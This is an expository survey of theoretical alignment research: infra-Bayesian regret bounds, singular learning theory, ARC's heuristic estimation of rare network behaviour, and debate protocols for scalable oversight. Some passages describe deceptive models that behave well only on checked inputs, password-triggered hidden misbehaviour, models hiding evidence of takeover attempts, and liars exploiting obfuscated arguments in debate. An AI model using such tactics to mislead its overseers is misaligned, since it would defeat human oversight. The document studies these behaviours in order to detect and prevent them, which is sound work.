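Appel and Kosoy study an agent that repeatedly takes an action, makes an observation and receives a reward between 0 and 1. In one of their examples, a household robot may have good probabilities for its own movements and for objects, but only a set of possible distributions for the people around it, whose behaviour may depend on earlier encounters with the robot. They measure regret against the reward that the true hypothesis guarantees. In the bit game with a coin, this benchmark is $750, not the $1,000 a clairvoyant would earn.

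Their main theorem bounds the regret of a particular algorithm:

regret ≤ 2T·D(ε) + α + 2Tδ, where ε = √(β/T).

β limits the total inaccuracy of the algorithm's predictor over T rounds, α limits the predictor's total over-optimism about rewards, and δ is the probability that either limit fails. D, the decision-estimation coefficient, measures how much reward per round the agent may have to give up while its actions reveal too little to distinguish the hypotheses, where ε sets the threshold for too little. If D shrinks in proportion to ε and β stays roughly constant, the first term grows like √T.

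A predictor can be accurate, in the sense that its forecasts fit the true hypothesis, and still be too optimistic, because a hypothesis is a set of possibilities. Suppose the true hypothesis is that an action's reward is at least 0.7, and the actual reward is 0.8. A predictor that keeps forecasting 0.9 never contradicts the hypothesis, but it is always too optimistic.

The predictor works like a prediction market, as in logical induction, and Appel and Kosoy cite the work of Garrabrant and colleagues as one inspiration. Each hypothesis has a bettor with a share of the total wealth, and the algorithm sets the market's odds so that the total stays the same whatever happens. If a hypothesis is true and the odds are far from it, its bettor reliably profits. No bettor can win more than the total wealth, so the odds cannot stay far from a true hypothesis for long. Another bettor, the pessimist,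 profits whenever the market's odds imply too high an expected reward.

For a finite number of hypotheses |H|, this gives β ≤ ln(2|H|/δ). With 1,000 hypotheses and a 1% chance of failure, the total error over any number of rounds is at most about 12, where each round can contribute at most 1. With a million hypotheses, the limit rises to about 19. Logical induction has no comparable bound, which is one of Kosoy's criticisms of it. But her market covers only observations, not unproved sentences. She hopes to cover those with "metacognitive" agents, which run programs and learn from the outputs.

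The theorem improved on earlier results. In one standard setting with finitely many states, where the agent plays T separate episodes, the best previous bound grew like T^(2/3) and the new one grows like √T. If we ignore other factors, the bound for a million episodes falls from 10,000 to 1,000. But the algorithm isn't computationally efficient, and nobody knows whether an efficient one can achieve a √T bound in this setting.

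In *Ambiguous Online Learning*, Kosoy (2025) studies a simpler case in which each hypothesis gives a set of allowed answers, without probabilities. For example, someone predicting a car's motion may know the physics but not what the driver will do. A car at rest may stay there or pull away, but its acceleration is limited. The learner also predicts a set, and makes a mistake if the set leaves out what happens (overconfidence) or includes something the true hypothesis rules out (underconfidence).

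In classical online learning, the number of mistakes a learner can be forced to make in N rounds either stays below a fixed limit or grows in proportion to N. Kosoy proves that ambiguous learning has a third possibility, growth like √N up to logarithmic factors. In one of her examples, each round presents a whole number and the answer is 0 or 1. For one unknown number the answer is always 1, and for every other number it may be either. The learner can allow only 1 for a number that has appeared at least √N times and never with the answer 0, and allow both answers otherwise. It makes at most about √N underconfidence mistakes, all on the number whose answer is always 1. Each overconfidence mistake requires √N earlier appearances of the same number, so there are at most √N of those. In 10,000 rounds, the learner makes at most about 200 mistakes in total.

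Both papers assume that the learner can recover from its errors. Suppose an agent has two buttons. Under one hypothesis, the left button leads permanently to a good state and the right to a bad one, and under another hypothesis it is the reverse. No agent can do well under both, because it cannot undo its first press. Kosoy calls such irreversible situations traps. The catastrophes that motivate her work are traps, so ordinary regret bounds are least informative about the errors that matter most. She treats this as an open problem. Under one proposal, the agent starts with actions known to be safe, uses them to discover others, and is compared only with the best policy it could have discovered safely.

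### From learner to protocol

To get from learners to alignment, Kosoy wants to change two other features of AIXI, the ideal agent from which her agenda also starts. AIXI's goal depends only on what it observes, but people care about things they never see, such as how many people have malaria. AIXI also gives more weight to hypotheses that describe its own inputs simply. But physicists look for simple equations about particles and fields, and these equations would become much more complicated if rewritten as rules for the colours reaching one person's retina. Kosoy's infra-Bayesian physicalism is meant to remove the agent's privileged point of view, so that hypotheses describe a universe in which the agent is one part.

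An AI system would then have to recognise its user as another agent in that universe and infer the user's goals. One difficulty is that any behaviour is optimal for the goal of behaving in exactly that way. Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann have argued on these grounds that nobody can infer goals from behaviour alone, but Kosoy argues that it can be done.

Her protocol, physicalist superimitation, which she calls hypothesised, builds on this physicalism and aims to learn the user's values reliably and act on them. In the comments on *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda*, her husband Marcus Ogren describes it mainly as a proof of concept. He guesses that researchers could eventually make some variant provably aligned, given assumptions about human psychology, and expects better ideas to follow. Another commenter had written a mostly critical review of infra-Bayesianism, including the physicalism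 that the protocol relies on. One reviewer thinks that plans to automate alignment research are more promising than the agenda, while another asks what the automated researchers would work on and suggests Kosoy's problems.

### The geometers' route

Singular learning theory starts from the models that people actually train. The mathematician Sumio Watanabe developed the theory, and Daniel Murfet of Timaeus has led its use in alignment. The theory uses algebraic geometry to describe which solutions a statistical model tends towards as the amount of data grows. This matters for alignment because two networks can fit the same training data and behave differently on other inputs.

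Imagine a Bayesian learner that begins with a spread of possible weights and sees n examples. It favours a region of weights according to the region's free energy, which is approximately

n × loss + λ log n.

Lower free energy is better. The loss measures how badly the best weights in the region fit the data. The learning coefficient λ measures how quickly the fit gets worse as the weights move away from the best ones, so it is small when many nearby weights fit the data almost as well.

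A model with a single weight w shows where λ comes from. Suppose its loss is w^(2k), where k is a positive whole number, so the best weight is 0.

1. After n examples, the learner gives each weight a relative probability of e^(−n·w^(2k)).
2. This stays close to 1 as long as n·w^(2k) is small, which means that w must be within about n^(−1/(2k)) of 0. The total probability of the region is therefore proportional to n^(−1/(2k)).
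3. The free energy is minus the logarithm of this total, or (1/(2k)) log n plus a constant. So λ = 1/(2k).

With k = 1, the loss is an ordinary parabola and λ is 1/2. With k = 2, the loss is flatter near its minimum and λ is 1/4. After a million examples, the favoured region is about 0.001 wide for k = 1 and 0.03 wide for k = 2.

Classical statistics assumes that the loss looks like a parabola in every direction, which gives λ = d/2 for a model with d weights. Neural networks violate this assumption because many different settings of the weights compute the same function. One example is a tiny network that multiplies its input by w₁ and then by w₂, when the correct output is always 0. Every setting with w₁ = 0 or w₂ = 0 gives the correct output, and these settings form two crossing lines. The crossing point is a singularity, and algebraic geometers have methods for calculating λ at such points.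 Here λ is 1/2, the value the classical formula gives for a model with one weight.

The formula also predicts that a learner can switch between solutions as data accumulate. Suppose one solution has a loss 0.001 higher than another, but its λ is lower by 10. At 10,000 examples, the higher loss adds 10 units of free energy and the lower λ removes 92, so the learner selects this solution. At a million examples, the higher loss adds 1,000 and the lower λ removes 138, so the learner selects the other one. The switch comes at about 117,000 examples, and someone who had watched only the first 100,000 would have seen no sign of it in the trend. But λ does not indicate which solution is aligned, so researchers would have to establish that separately.

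### The distance to deep networks

The common objection to this work is that its guarantees do not apply to the networks that companies deploy. Kosoy's √T bound, for example, also grows as S^(3/2), where S is the number of states. A room with 30 objects, each in one of ten positions, has 10^30 states, which makes the bound useless. An agent could group states and leave the details within each group unspecified, which infra-Bayesian hypotheses allow. Kosoy is also looking for a language that builds models of the world from parts and still permits efficient learning. Neither idea has yet produced a guarantee for a large language model.

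In an interview with Will Petillo, Kosoy accepts that nobody has a mathematical theory of why deep learning works, and describes three ways her theory could still matter. Others might develop the missing theory, which could then be combined with hers. Her theory might lead to new algorithms that people understand from the start. Or engineers might design practical systems by analogy with idealised ones that are provably aligned, as they designed deep Q-learning by analogy with a simpler algorithm with a theory behind it. She also argues that experiments alone are not enough to predict a sudden change outside the range they cover.

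The third route needs the least from the mathematics, but it provides only an analogy, and the programme was meant to provide guarantees. The other two routes need time. In the interview, Kosoy expected it to be several decades before AI threatened human existence, and her case is much weaker if the threat comes sooner. More people might speed up the work, and Kosoy has recorded lectures for newcomers.

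Singular learning theorists can answer the objection more directly, because λ is defined for real networks. Nobody can calculate λ algebraically for a network with millions of weights, but researchers can estimate it by sampling weights near the trained ones and measuring how much the loss rises. Kosoy told Petillo that people in this field have much closer contact with experiments than she or MIRI does. She leaves deep learning theory to others, partly because academics already give it plenty of attention and partly because a breakthrough could make AI more capable.

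The theorem's free energy formula describes an ideal Bayesian learner with a great deal of data. Companies train networks by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in small steps and may never reach the solution that the formula favours. A measured λ can therefore be informative about a network, but the theorem does not guarantee anything about how that network will behave.

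## The case for heuristic arguments about neural networks

The Alignment Research Center (ARC), Paul Christiano's non-profit in Berkeley, wants to predict a neural network's behavior from its weights. Its researchers would like to calculate how often a model will do something catastrophic without running the model until it does. ARC has described its research as an attempt to combine formal verification with mechanistic interpretability, the study of what a network's parts do.

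ARC uses heuristic arguments rather than proofs because proofs about large networks give very weak conclusions. Suppose a neuron adds up 10,000 numbers, each of them 1 or −1. Someone who knows nothing else can prove only that the total lies between −10,000 and 10,000. If the signs are unrelated, the total will almost certainly be within 400 of zero. To prove the narrower range for a particular network, a mathematician would have to rule out every way the signs could line up. A large network has millions of such sums, with each layer feeding the next, so the provable ranges soon become too wide to use. ARC instead assumes that the signs are unrelated until someone finds a reason to think otherwise. Whether that assumption is good enough for a safety argument is disputed.

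### The presumption of independence

ARC calls this assumption the presumption of independence, and number theorists have long reasoned in the same way. For example, twin primes are pairs of primes that differ by 2, such as 11 and 13. Nobody has proved that there are infinitely many, but number theorists can use this kind of assumption to estimate how many there are below a million.

1. Near a large number n, about one number in ln n is prime. If the primality of n and of n + 2 were independent, both would be prime with probability 1/(ln n)². Adding this up to a million gives about 6,250 pairs.
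2. The two are not independent, because if n is odd, so is n + 2. Allowing for this doubles the estimate to about 12,500.
3. Divisibility by 3 has the opposite effect. Two unrelated numbers both escape it with probability 4/9, but n and n + 2 do so with probability 1/3. The estimate falls to about 9,400.
4. Similar corrections for 5, 7 and all larger primes bring it to about 8,250. The true number is 8,169.

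This is a heuristic argument in ARC's sense. Revising an estimate can make it less accurate, even when the revision corrects a real mistake. The second step did this because the errors in the first estimate had partly cancelled.

### No coincidences

ARC's approach also depends on there being a findable reason whenever a heuristic estimate is badly wrong. Timothy Gowers calls this kind of belief the "no coincidence principle", and Christiano (2026), in *Returning to ARC*, says that most practising mathematicians and physicists hold some form of it. One of Christiano's examples is a search algorithm that someone expects to work 1% of the time but that works 99% of the time. He argues that in essentially every such case, people have eventually understood the dynamics well enough for their predictions to roughly match the experiment.

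In 2025 ARC proposed a version that mathematicians could try to prove or refute. It concerns reversible circuits, which scramble a string of 3n bits in a way that can be undone. A circuit has the relevant property if no input ending in n zeros produces an output ending in n zeros. With n = 10, about a million inputs end in ten zeros, and a random output ends in ten zeros about once in 1,024 tries. A random circuit should therefore produce about a thousand matches, and the chance that it produces none is roughly e^(−1,024). If a circuit produces none, the principle implies that something about its structure explains why.

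ARC conjectures that there is a single efficient checker that reads a circuit and a short piece of advice, then accepts or rejects the circuit. Every circuit with the property must have some advice that makes the checker accept it, while at least 99% of random circuits must have none. Most complexity theorists would expect this to be impossible if the checker had to be right about every circuit, so the conjecture lets it wrongly accept a few.

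Critics can point to the Hadamard conjecture as a possible counterexample. It states that for every multiple of 4, a square grid with that many rows can be filled with 1s and −1s so that any two rows agree in exactly half their places. Under the simplest presumption of independence, large grids of this kind should not exist, yet mathematicians have built them in infinitely many sizes. Most expect the conjecture to be true, but nobody has a simple heuristic argument for it.

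An explanation can also be too long to be useful, so ARC proposed scoring explanations by surprise accounting. The score is the explanation's length in bits plus the surprise that remains after taking it into account, and a lower total is better. Suppose a circuit with a ten-bit input outputs 1 on all 1,024 inputs. Someone who expected each output to be 0 or 1 with equal probability would have 1,024 bits of surprise, the same as for 1,024 heads in a row. If the last gate computes "A or not A", pointing this out might take 20 bits and would leave no surprise. Listing all the outputs would also leave no surprise, but the list takes 1,024 bits, so the total is no lower than with no explanation.

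### Calculating an average from the weights

The ReLU is a standard component of neural networks that passes a positive number through unchanged and turns a negative one into 0. Suppose its input Z follows a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. A computer could estimate the average output by drawing 10,000 values of Z. The outputs have a standard deviation of about 0.584, so the estimate would typically be off by 0.584/√10,000, or about 0.006. Calculus gives the answer exactly:

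mean of ReLU(Z) = ∫₀^∞ z · e^(−z²/2)/√(2π) dz = 1/√(2π) ≈ 0.399.

To bring the sampling error down to 0.0001 would take about 34 million draws.

A second layer is harder. Suppose another neuron takes the difference of two independent such outputs and applies a ReLU to it. The difference has mean 0 and standard deviation 0.826.

1. If the difference followed a bell curve, the average output would be 0.826 × 0.399, or about 0.329.
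2. It does not follow one. Both inputs to the subtraction are 0 a quarter of the time, so the difference is exactly 0 far too often, and it also takes large values too often. A correction for this departure lowers the estimate to about 0.313.
3. The exact answer is 0.282, so some structure is still missing.

The correction in the second step uses a cumulant. Cumulants are a series of statistics that starts with the mean, followed by variances and covariances, and then measures of departure from a bell curve. ARC's method, cumulant propagation, starts with the input's cumulants and calculates each layer's cumulants from those of the layer before, dropping the higher ones to save time. It works better in wide networks than in this example, because the distribution of a neuron that adds up hundreds of terms is closer to a bell curve.

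### Rare outputs in small transformers

ARC tried estimation on language models before it turned to simpler networks. Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton took small transformers, the type of network behind chatbots, and specified the distribution of inputs exactly. They then tried to estimate how often a model's first choice for the next word or word fragment would be a particular one that it very rarely chose.

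They compared two methods with naive sampling. Importance sampling searches for inputs that produce the rare output, samples such inputs more often, and corrects for the oversampling. Activation extrapolation fits a probability distribution to the model's internal values on ordinary inputs and extends it to the region where the model would produce the rare output. Both methods use the model's internals, and Hilton reports in the talk *Low probability estimation* that such methods beat naive sampling. Importance sampling worked better than activation extrapolation, although extrapolation is closer to the kind of estimate ARC wants.

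ARC has a reason not to rely on search, which can miss rare misbehavior. A model might misbehave only when its input contains a secret 40-bit password, which it stores in a scrambled form nobody can reverse. No practical search would find the password, but someone who understood the mechanism could still calculate that a random 40-bit string would trigger the misbehavior about once in a trillion tries.

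### Matching sampling

The team then moved to simpler networks and adopted a precise target, the matching sampling principle, under which a mechanistic estimate should be at least as accurate as random sampling for the same amount of computing. The Alignment Research Center previously had no benchmark for deciding when an estimate was good enough, according to its *Competing with sampling* (2025).

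Suppose someone samples 1/ε² inputs, so that ε = 0.01 means 10,000 of them. For every type of network, the principle states, there is an estimator, and for every setting of the weights there is an explanation not much longer than the list of weights, such that for every ε

- the running time is at most a constant times (1/ε²) × (the time to run the network once), and
- the average squared error is at most ε² × (the average variance of the outputs).

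The averages are over randomly chosen questions about the same network. If there were only one question, the "explanation" could simply be its answer.

The estimator must also be mechanistic, a term ARC has not managed to define. Suppose a rough argument from the weights suggests that a network's average output is 0, and someone then runs it on 100 inputs and gets 1 every time. Someone estimating by sampling would conclude that the average is near 1. A mechanistic estimator with no further explanation must answer 100/2ⁿ, where n is the number of input bits, because nothing in the structure connects the checked inputs with the rest. This answer looks perverse for an ordinary network, but a deceptive model might behave well on exactly the inputs that people check. In the Alignment Research Center's *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, Mike Winer summarises the rule as never assuming that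 unseen behaviour resembles observed behaviour, even for a component of the model.

ARC argues for the principle on the grounds that a gap which sampling can detect must have a cause. Suppose a circuit should output 1 half the time but does so 49% of the time, a gap that sampling would reveal after about 10,000 runs. The cause might be that several gates reuse the same inputs, in which case an explanation can describe that reuse. Or it might be that only ten of the input bits matter, and the circuit happens to output 1 on 49% of their 1,024 combinations. The explanation then needs to specify only the ten bits, because the estimator has time to check all 1,024 combinations.

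Matching the accuracy of sampling is a weak requirement for very rare events. If something happens once in a billion runs, an estimate of zero has a squared error of 10^(−18), while a million samples give an expected squared error of 10^(−15), a thousand times larger. *ARC's outperforming random sampling explained* illustrates this problem with a combination lock. To help prevent catastrophes, an estimator must do far better than the principle requires. ARC expects estimators to do so for trained networks, because these networks have a great deal of structure to exploit.

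### What ARC has shown so far

The main result concerns networks with random weights, which every network has before training. *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) studies multilayer perceptrons, in which every neuron in one layer feeds every neuron in the next. Its algorithm uses the weights of a particular network to estimate its average output on normally distributed inputs, without running the network.

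For a network with n neurons per layer, sampling reaches a typical error of ε in time proportional to n²/ε². The best algorithm takes time proportional to n/ε², which is n times faster, ignoring constant factors. The proof holds for a fixed number of layers, for neurons that compute polynomials, and only when ε² is no larger than about 1/n². Wu and colleagues also tested ReLU networks. With four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their best algorithms beat sampling at budgets spanning seven orders of magnitude, sometimes by a factor of over 100.

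They measured compute in arithmetic operations. Alignment Research Center's *Mechanistic estimation for wide random MLPs* adds that the algorithms often take longer to run than sampling, since nobody has seriously optimised them for the hardware. The algorithms also scale worse with depth. The results on rare events are more relevant to safety. N samples give almost no information about events much rarer than 1/N. With a similar amount of arithmetic, ARC's algorithm sometimes estimated probabilities 100 times smaller than 1/N to within 30%.

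ARC has also studied random products, in which many simple random factors are multiplied together. One example is the chance that a random direction in space lies on the positive side of k random planes through the origin. If the planes were independent, this would be 1/2^k, or about one in a million for 20 planes, but two planes that lie close together raise or lower it. ARC's method multiplies in one plane at a time, then simplifies the result to keep it manageable, retaining the information most likely to affect the final average. ARC's *Mechanistic estimation for expectations of random products* reports that such methods roughly match or beat sampling on this problem and on counting the solutions of random logic formulas. They still do worse than sampling on a third problem, estimating the permanent of a random matrix of 0s and 1s.

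None of these problems involves learned structure. ARC compares them to the base case of a proof by induction. The inductive step is the effect of each training step, which ARC expects to be much harder to handle. Training can make particular high-order cumulants important, and the present algorithm drops them. In 2025 ARC reported substantial progress on networks with one very wide hidden layer in which training changes only the last set of weights. It has also published AlgZoo, a collection of tiny networks trained on simple tasks such as finding the second-largest number in a list. In 2026 Christiano wrote that ARC could not yet fully explain even the simplest networks, and that success on AlgZoo would be a huge milestone.

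### How an estimate would enter training

*Competing with sampling* starts from a simple training scheme.

1. Developers build a detector that examines a model's output and returns 1 if it is catastrophic and 0 if not. The detector might be a team of AI systems with plenty of time to investigate.
2. One process searches for the kinds of input that make catastrophe most likely.
3. Another process adjusts the model to make catastrophe less likely on those inputs.

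The third step requires an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. Suppose the probability is one in a billion. A million training samples would have about a 0.1% chance of including a catastrophe, so ordinary training would almost certainly not correct the fault. If the model then answered ten billion queries, it would cause about ten catastrophes. A mechanistic estimate changes smoothly with the weights, so gradient descent could reduce it directly, even if no catastrophe had occurred.

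ARC illustrates the possible gain with a catastrophe detector that returns 1 only if three conditions all hold. If each condition holds once in a million runs, and the model's structure shows that they are independent, the probability of catastrophe is 10^(−18). Estimating the three probabilities separately takes about three million samples, whereas direct sampling would take about 10^18. But if the three conditions had a common cause, the probability of catastrophe could be as high as one in a million, and an estimator that missed that cause could underestimate it by a factor of a trillion.

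Wu and colleagues tried a harmless version of such training. They trained one network to imitate a second, random network by reducing a mechanistic estimate of the difference between them. This worked, but no better than ordinary training.

### Objections and replies

Critics, among them a former ARC researcher, doubt that heuristic arguments can extend to language models. One difficulty is that some of a model's behavior has no explanation inside the model. A model follows "Barack" with "Obama" because its training text did, for reasons that lie in American history. So an explanation has to assume some facts about the data. But if it can also assume that the model behaves well when asked to, it is useless for safety.

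ARC now distinguishes more sharply between computation and the outside world. It holds that everything in a purely computational system has an explanation. Chess between two programs is an example, since the rules are also a program. ARC would estimate how often one program beats the other by analysing both, and would expect this to take less computing than playing the games. It is willing to learn facts about the outside world from samples. Winer's reason for the distinction is that training has optimised a model's parameters to look good to people, and quite possibly to fool them, while nothing has optimised nature in that way. This is less convincing for a model that mostly interacts with other AI systems, which training has optimised too.

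Another worry is that a search for explanations will focus on the wrong things. Suppose a model has learned that apples fall and that the Moon orbits the Earth, without connecting the two. A search that rewards deeper explanations might rediscover gravity and run out of computing time before it reached anything about deception. ARC's answer is to explain the whole model. The explanation would grow alongside training and record all the structure that training adds, while the estimator would compute the unstructured detail. This removes the need to choose what to explain, but it is a far more ambitious goal.

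A network's structure may also be impossible to find after training. Most cryptographers believe that someone can scramble a program so thoroughly that no efficient observer learns anything from the code beyond what the program does. Winer accepts that analyzing the finished weights would then be hopeless in the worst case, a problem related to the hidden backdoors that ARC has studied. His solution is to monitor training as it happens. This would not work for a developer who builds on an older model whose training nobody monitored.

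Even a perfect estimator would need a well-defined question. Christiano says it would never report that a model "is trying" to take over. Someone might ask it how likely an investigator would be to find something horribly wrong, and the estimated probability should rise sharply once the model began an attempt. This fails if the model can hide the evidence from any investigation, and Christiano has only a partial idea of how to refer to the hidden facts. A related proposal, to detect when a model gets a good result for the wrong reasons, is mostly on hold, and Winer says he cannot begin to explain how it would work. He also thinks the most neglected part of the agenda is the question of what to align a model to.

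### Christiano's two bets

Christiano led safety work at the US government's main AI agency from 2024 to 2026 and remains an adviser there. In 2026 he returned to ARC as executive director, and Hilton stayed on as head of research. He thinks there is a 20–30% chance that existing methods of alignment and control will break down before AI is broadly superhuman. People would then have months or years to find something else in chaotic conditions, so he wants some of the thinking done in advance. *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026) describes ARC's work as a theoretical backup plan.

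The plan assumes that all computational phenomena have good explanations, which Christiano considers very likely. It also assumes that finding an explanation for a network's behaviour is not much harder than finding the network. Mathematicians have both discovered and explained thousands of phenomena by hand, so he hopes that gradient descent, which discovers the behaviour of networks, can also find the explanations. He thinks this is less than 50% likely. The comparison with mathematics may make the second assumption seem more plausible than it is, since some mathematical problems have gone centuries without an explanation and gradient descent has no record of producing one.

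He gives ARC about a 10% chance of achieving its most ambitious goals before superhuman AI makes its researchers obsolete. He estimates that its work over the next few years might reduce the risk of an AI takeover from, say, 20% to 19.6%. In October, he told reporters that the chance of success was closer to 10% than to 50%, according to BetaKit's *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI's "dangerous moment"* (2026).

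The people making the attempt are mostly theorists. Winer came from physics, and MATS, a training programme for AI safety researchers, advertises places at ARC for fellows with a strong background in mathematics. eregis (2025), who spent two weeks at ARC at Winer's invitation, writes in *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* that it had a reputation for being unusually theoretical and abstract. ARC expects to grow quickly and is hiring an engineer to automate as much of its research as possible.

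It is easier for an outsider to tell whether ARC is failing than to judge progress in agent foundations. Christiano calls ARC's agenda a specific and falsifiable technical bet, and he is prepared to abandon any method that does not scale as well as training. If the agenda fails, he sees a significant probability that ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months. He may not have much more time than that to work on it. According to *On Dwarkesh Patel's November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026), Patel summarised Christiano's view as a one-in-three chance that, without a slowdown, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government will exist within a year.

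## The case for complexity theory and cryptography

ARC hopes to predict what a network will do by studying its structure. Complexity theorists and cryptographers usually assume that the weaker party can't understand how the stronger one works and can only question it. Since the 1980s they have studied what a verifier with little time can learn from a far more powerful prover who may lie. Supporters of this approach think the resulting theorems carry over to cases such as an engineer who has ten minutes to check a model that has rewritten half of a company's software.

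Alignment researchers call this problem scalable oversight. The theorems don't depend on the prover's good intentions, so in principle they would hold even for a system trying to deceive its overseer.

### Checking a prover who may lie

Suppose a colour-blind man has a red ball and a green ball that look identical to him. A friend claims that they differ in colour. He holds them behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, shows them to her again and asks whether he did. If the balls differ, she always answers correctly, but if they don't, she has to guess, and her chance of guessing right twenty times in a row is about one in a million. By repeating the test, he can therefore verify a difference he can't see.

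This is an interactive proof. The verifier asks questions that the prover can't predict, accepts true claims, and almost never accepts false ones.

Complexity theorists classify questions by the resources needed to answer them. A polynomial-time verifier takes a number of steps that grows no faster than some fixed power of the question's length. NP is the class of questions for which a "yes" has a written proof that such a verifier can check. For example, anyone given a factor below 1,000 of a number can check it by division. PSPACE is the class of questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory, even if it needs exponentially many steps. It includes finding the perfect move in a board game with a limited number of turns. Most complexity theorists believe that PSPACE is much larger than NP, but nobody has proved it.

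A polynomial-time verifier who only reads a written argument from a single prover can settle only NP questions. Adi Shamir proved in a 1992 paper that the verifier can settle every PSPACE question by cross-questioning the prover. But Shamir's method turns the question into algebra, so it requires an exact definition of a correct answer. An overseer judging whether a contract is fair has no such definition and can only read a clause and give an opinion. In *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023), Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras treat human judgement as a black box that answers questions without revealing how. They point out that Shamir's theorem is false for computations that consult a black box, but that a verifier can still check such computations if two provers compete.

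### Two debaters and 1,024 numbers

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed a zero-sum game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Each gives an answer, then they take turns making short statements, and a human judge picks the winner. The proposal depends on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie."

Write H for the judge's verdict on a question q. A single adviser succeeds if there is some argument x that convinces the judge:

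∃x H(q, x).

In a debate, Alice needs an opening statement x₁ such that, for every reply y₁ from Bob, she has a further statement x₂, and so on:

∃x₁ ∀y₁ ∃x₂ ∀y₂ … H(q, x₁, y₁, x₂, y₂, …).

Every PSPACE question can be written in this second form, with a polynomial number of turns. Irving and colleagues conclude that every such question has a polynomial-time judge under which optimal play leads to the right answer.

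A dispute about a sum shows how this works. Alice says 1,024 numbers add up to 50,100. The true total is 50,000, but the judge has time to look up only one of the numbers.

1. Alice must give a total for each half of the list. She says 24,100 and 26,000, and the judge checks that these add up to 50,100.
2. Bob points to a half whose total is wrong. Here it is the first half, which really adds up to 24,000.
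3. Alice splits that half in two and gives a total for each part, and Bob chooses again. The disputed range shrinks from 1,024 numbers to 512, then to 256, and after ten halvings to a single number.
4. The judge looks up this number. If it differs from the value Alice gave, she loses.

Two true totals can't add up to a false one, so if Alice lies, Bob can always choose a half whose total is false. If Alice is honest, all her totals are true, and Bob loses whichever halves he chooses. The judge does ten additions and looks up one number, instead of doing 1,023 additions. A single adviser could give the judge the same totals, but the judge wouldn't know where to look. If the adviser had lied about only one number, a judge who checked one at random would have a 1 in 1,024 chance of finding it.

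Irving and colleagues use the same method to count the primes below 2ⁿ. With n = 100, a hundred rounds reduce a dispute over about 10³⁰ numbers to a dispute over a single number, which the judge can check.

They also ran a small experiment on images of handwritten digits. The judge was a neural network that saw only six pixels of each image. Two programs saw the whole image and revealed three pixels each, one to support the true digit and the other to support a false one. The judge was right 59.4% of the time when the six pixels were chosen at random and 88.9% of the time when they came from a debate. In those debates, the second program had to name its false digit in advance. Without that requirement, the judge's accuracy fell to 74.4%.

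Irving and colleagues didn't claim the theorem proved that debate would work with human judges. They worried that judges might believe whatever they wanted to hear, or fail to follow an argument about unfamiliar concepts. They also worried that training might never settle on honest play. For instance, two honest debaters might forget how to expose lies, and then one could start lying again and win.

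### An honest debater with a limited budget

Optimal play is a strong assumption. To debate the number of primes below 2^100, an honest Bob must know how many primes lie in each half of that range, which no real model could work out. A theorem about debaters with unlimited computing power doesn't show whether honesty still wins when that power is limited.

The 2023 paper on doubly-efficient debate answers this objection for a narrower class of problems. Suppose a task takes T steps, some of which require human judgement. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest debater can win in about T log T steps, even against a dishonest opponent with unlimited computing power. The judge consults people a fixed number of times, however long the task. In the simplest version, one debater writes down every step, the other names one that is wrong, and the judge checks only that step.

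People don't always agree, so another version allows for uncertain judgements. Suppose a researcher asks for a review of the evidence on whether caffeine helps students learn. Alice leaves out one study and estimates that three-quarters of people would find a clear flaw in its methods. If Bob objects, the judge asks human raters whether they see a clear flaw. Alice wins if the share who do is close enough to three-quarters.

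This version assumes that small errors in the judgements don't add up to a large error in the conclusion. Specifically, it assumes that if every probability shifts by at most some amount, the probability of the final answer shifts by at most K times that amount. Under this assumption, the correct side wins at least 60% of the time, and the judge can become more certain by repeating the debate. For example, the majority verdict of 101 independent debates would be right about 98% of the time.

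The theorem proves that the number of judgements doesn't grow with the length of the task, but not that collecting that many is feasible. The number grows as K², and with the constants in the published protocol, one disputed step requires about 20 million judgements even when K is 1.

The protocol also gives up much of the power of the original 2018 version, in which Alice explained only the parts that Bob challenged. She now has to write out the complete argument in a form that people could check from beginning to end if they had the time. For a large piece of software, this would mean documenting why every part works, in enough detail to answer any plausible criticism in advance.

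### The flaw that nobody can find

Researchers found by experiment that challenging one part at a time also has a weakness. Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people debate physics problems in front of a judge who didn't know the answers. Irving described the results in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation. Barnes fixed several faults in the rules but found one she could not fix. A debater could give a long, complicated argument that was false somewhere, though neither side knew where. The honest debater could only say that there was probably a mistake, and the liar would reply that an opponent who knew of a mistake should be able to point to it.

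Researchers call this the obfuscated arguments problem. Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, illustrate it with the product of two very large primes. A quick test can show that the number isn't prime, but nobody knows a quick way to find its factors. Alice claims that the number is prime. She divides the possible factors into ranges and says that no range contains a factor. Bob knows she is lying, but he would have to find a factor to identify a range she is lying about. In the dispute over the sum, he could find the false half by adding up the numbers himself.

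In their solution, Alice still breaks her claim into subclaims, but Bob gives each one a probability instead of choosing which to attack. Alice then chooses a subclaim where she thinks his probability is too high or too low.

Suppose Alice supports a false claim with ten subclaims, all of which must be true for her argument to hold. Nine are true, and neither debater can tell which one is false.

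1. Under the old rules Bob would pick the false subclaim one time in ten. If Alice used the same trick for six rounds, his chance of following the flaw to the end would be one in a million.
2. Under the new rules he says that each subclaim is 90% likely to be true and that they can't all be. Alice's main claim therefore has a probability of zero, and she earns nothing for making it.
3. She can still bet that 90% is too low for one of the subclaims. She gains 0.1 if it is true and loses 0.9 if it is false. On average she makes 0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.
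4. If she bets that 90% is too high, she also makes nothing on average.

Alice can't locate the flaw either, so she can't profit from it. But if Bob gives a true subclaim a low probability, an honest Alice who knows the answers can pursue it down to a question that people answer directly. The rewards increase with each round so that her final win outweighs any earlier losses.

Under the general theorem, an honest estimator can limit a dishonest prover's average reward with a moderate amount of extra computation. An honest prover can win against any estimator, but only if she knows the answers to her subclaims and her argument is stable. An argument is ρ-stable if its conclusion has a probability of at most ρε of being wrong whenever each subclaim has a probability of at most ε of being wrong.

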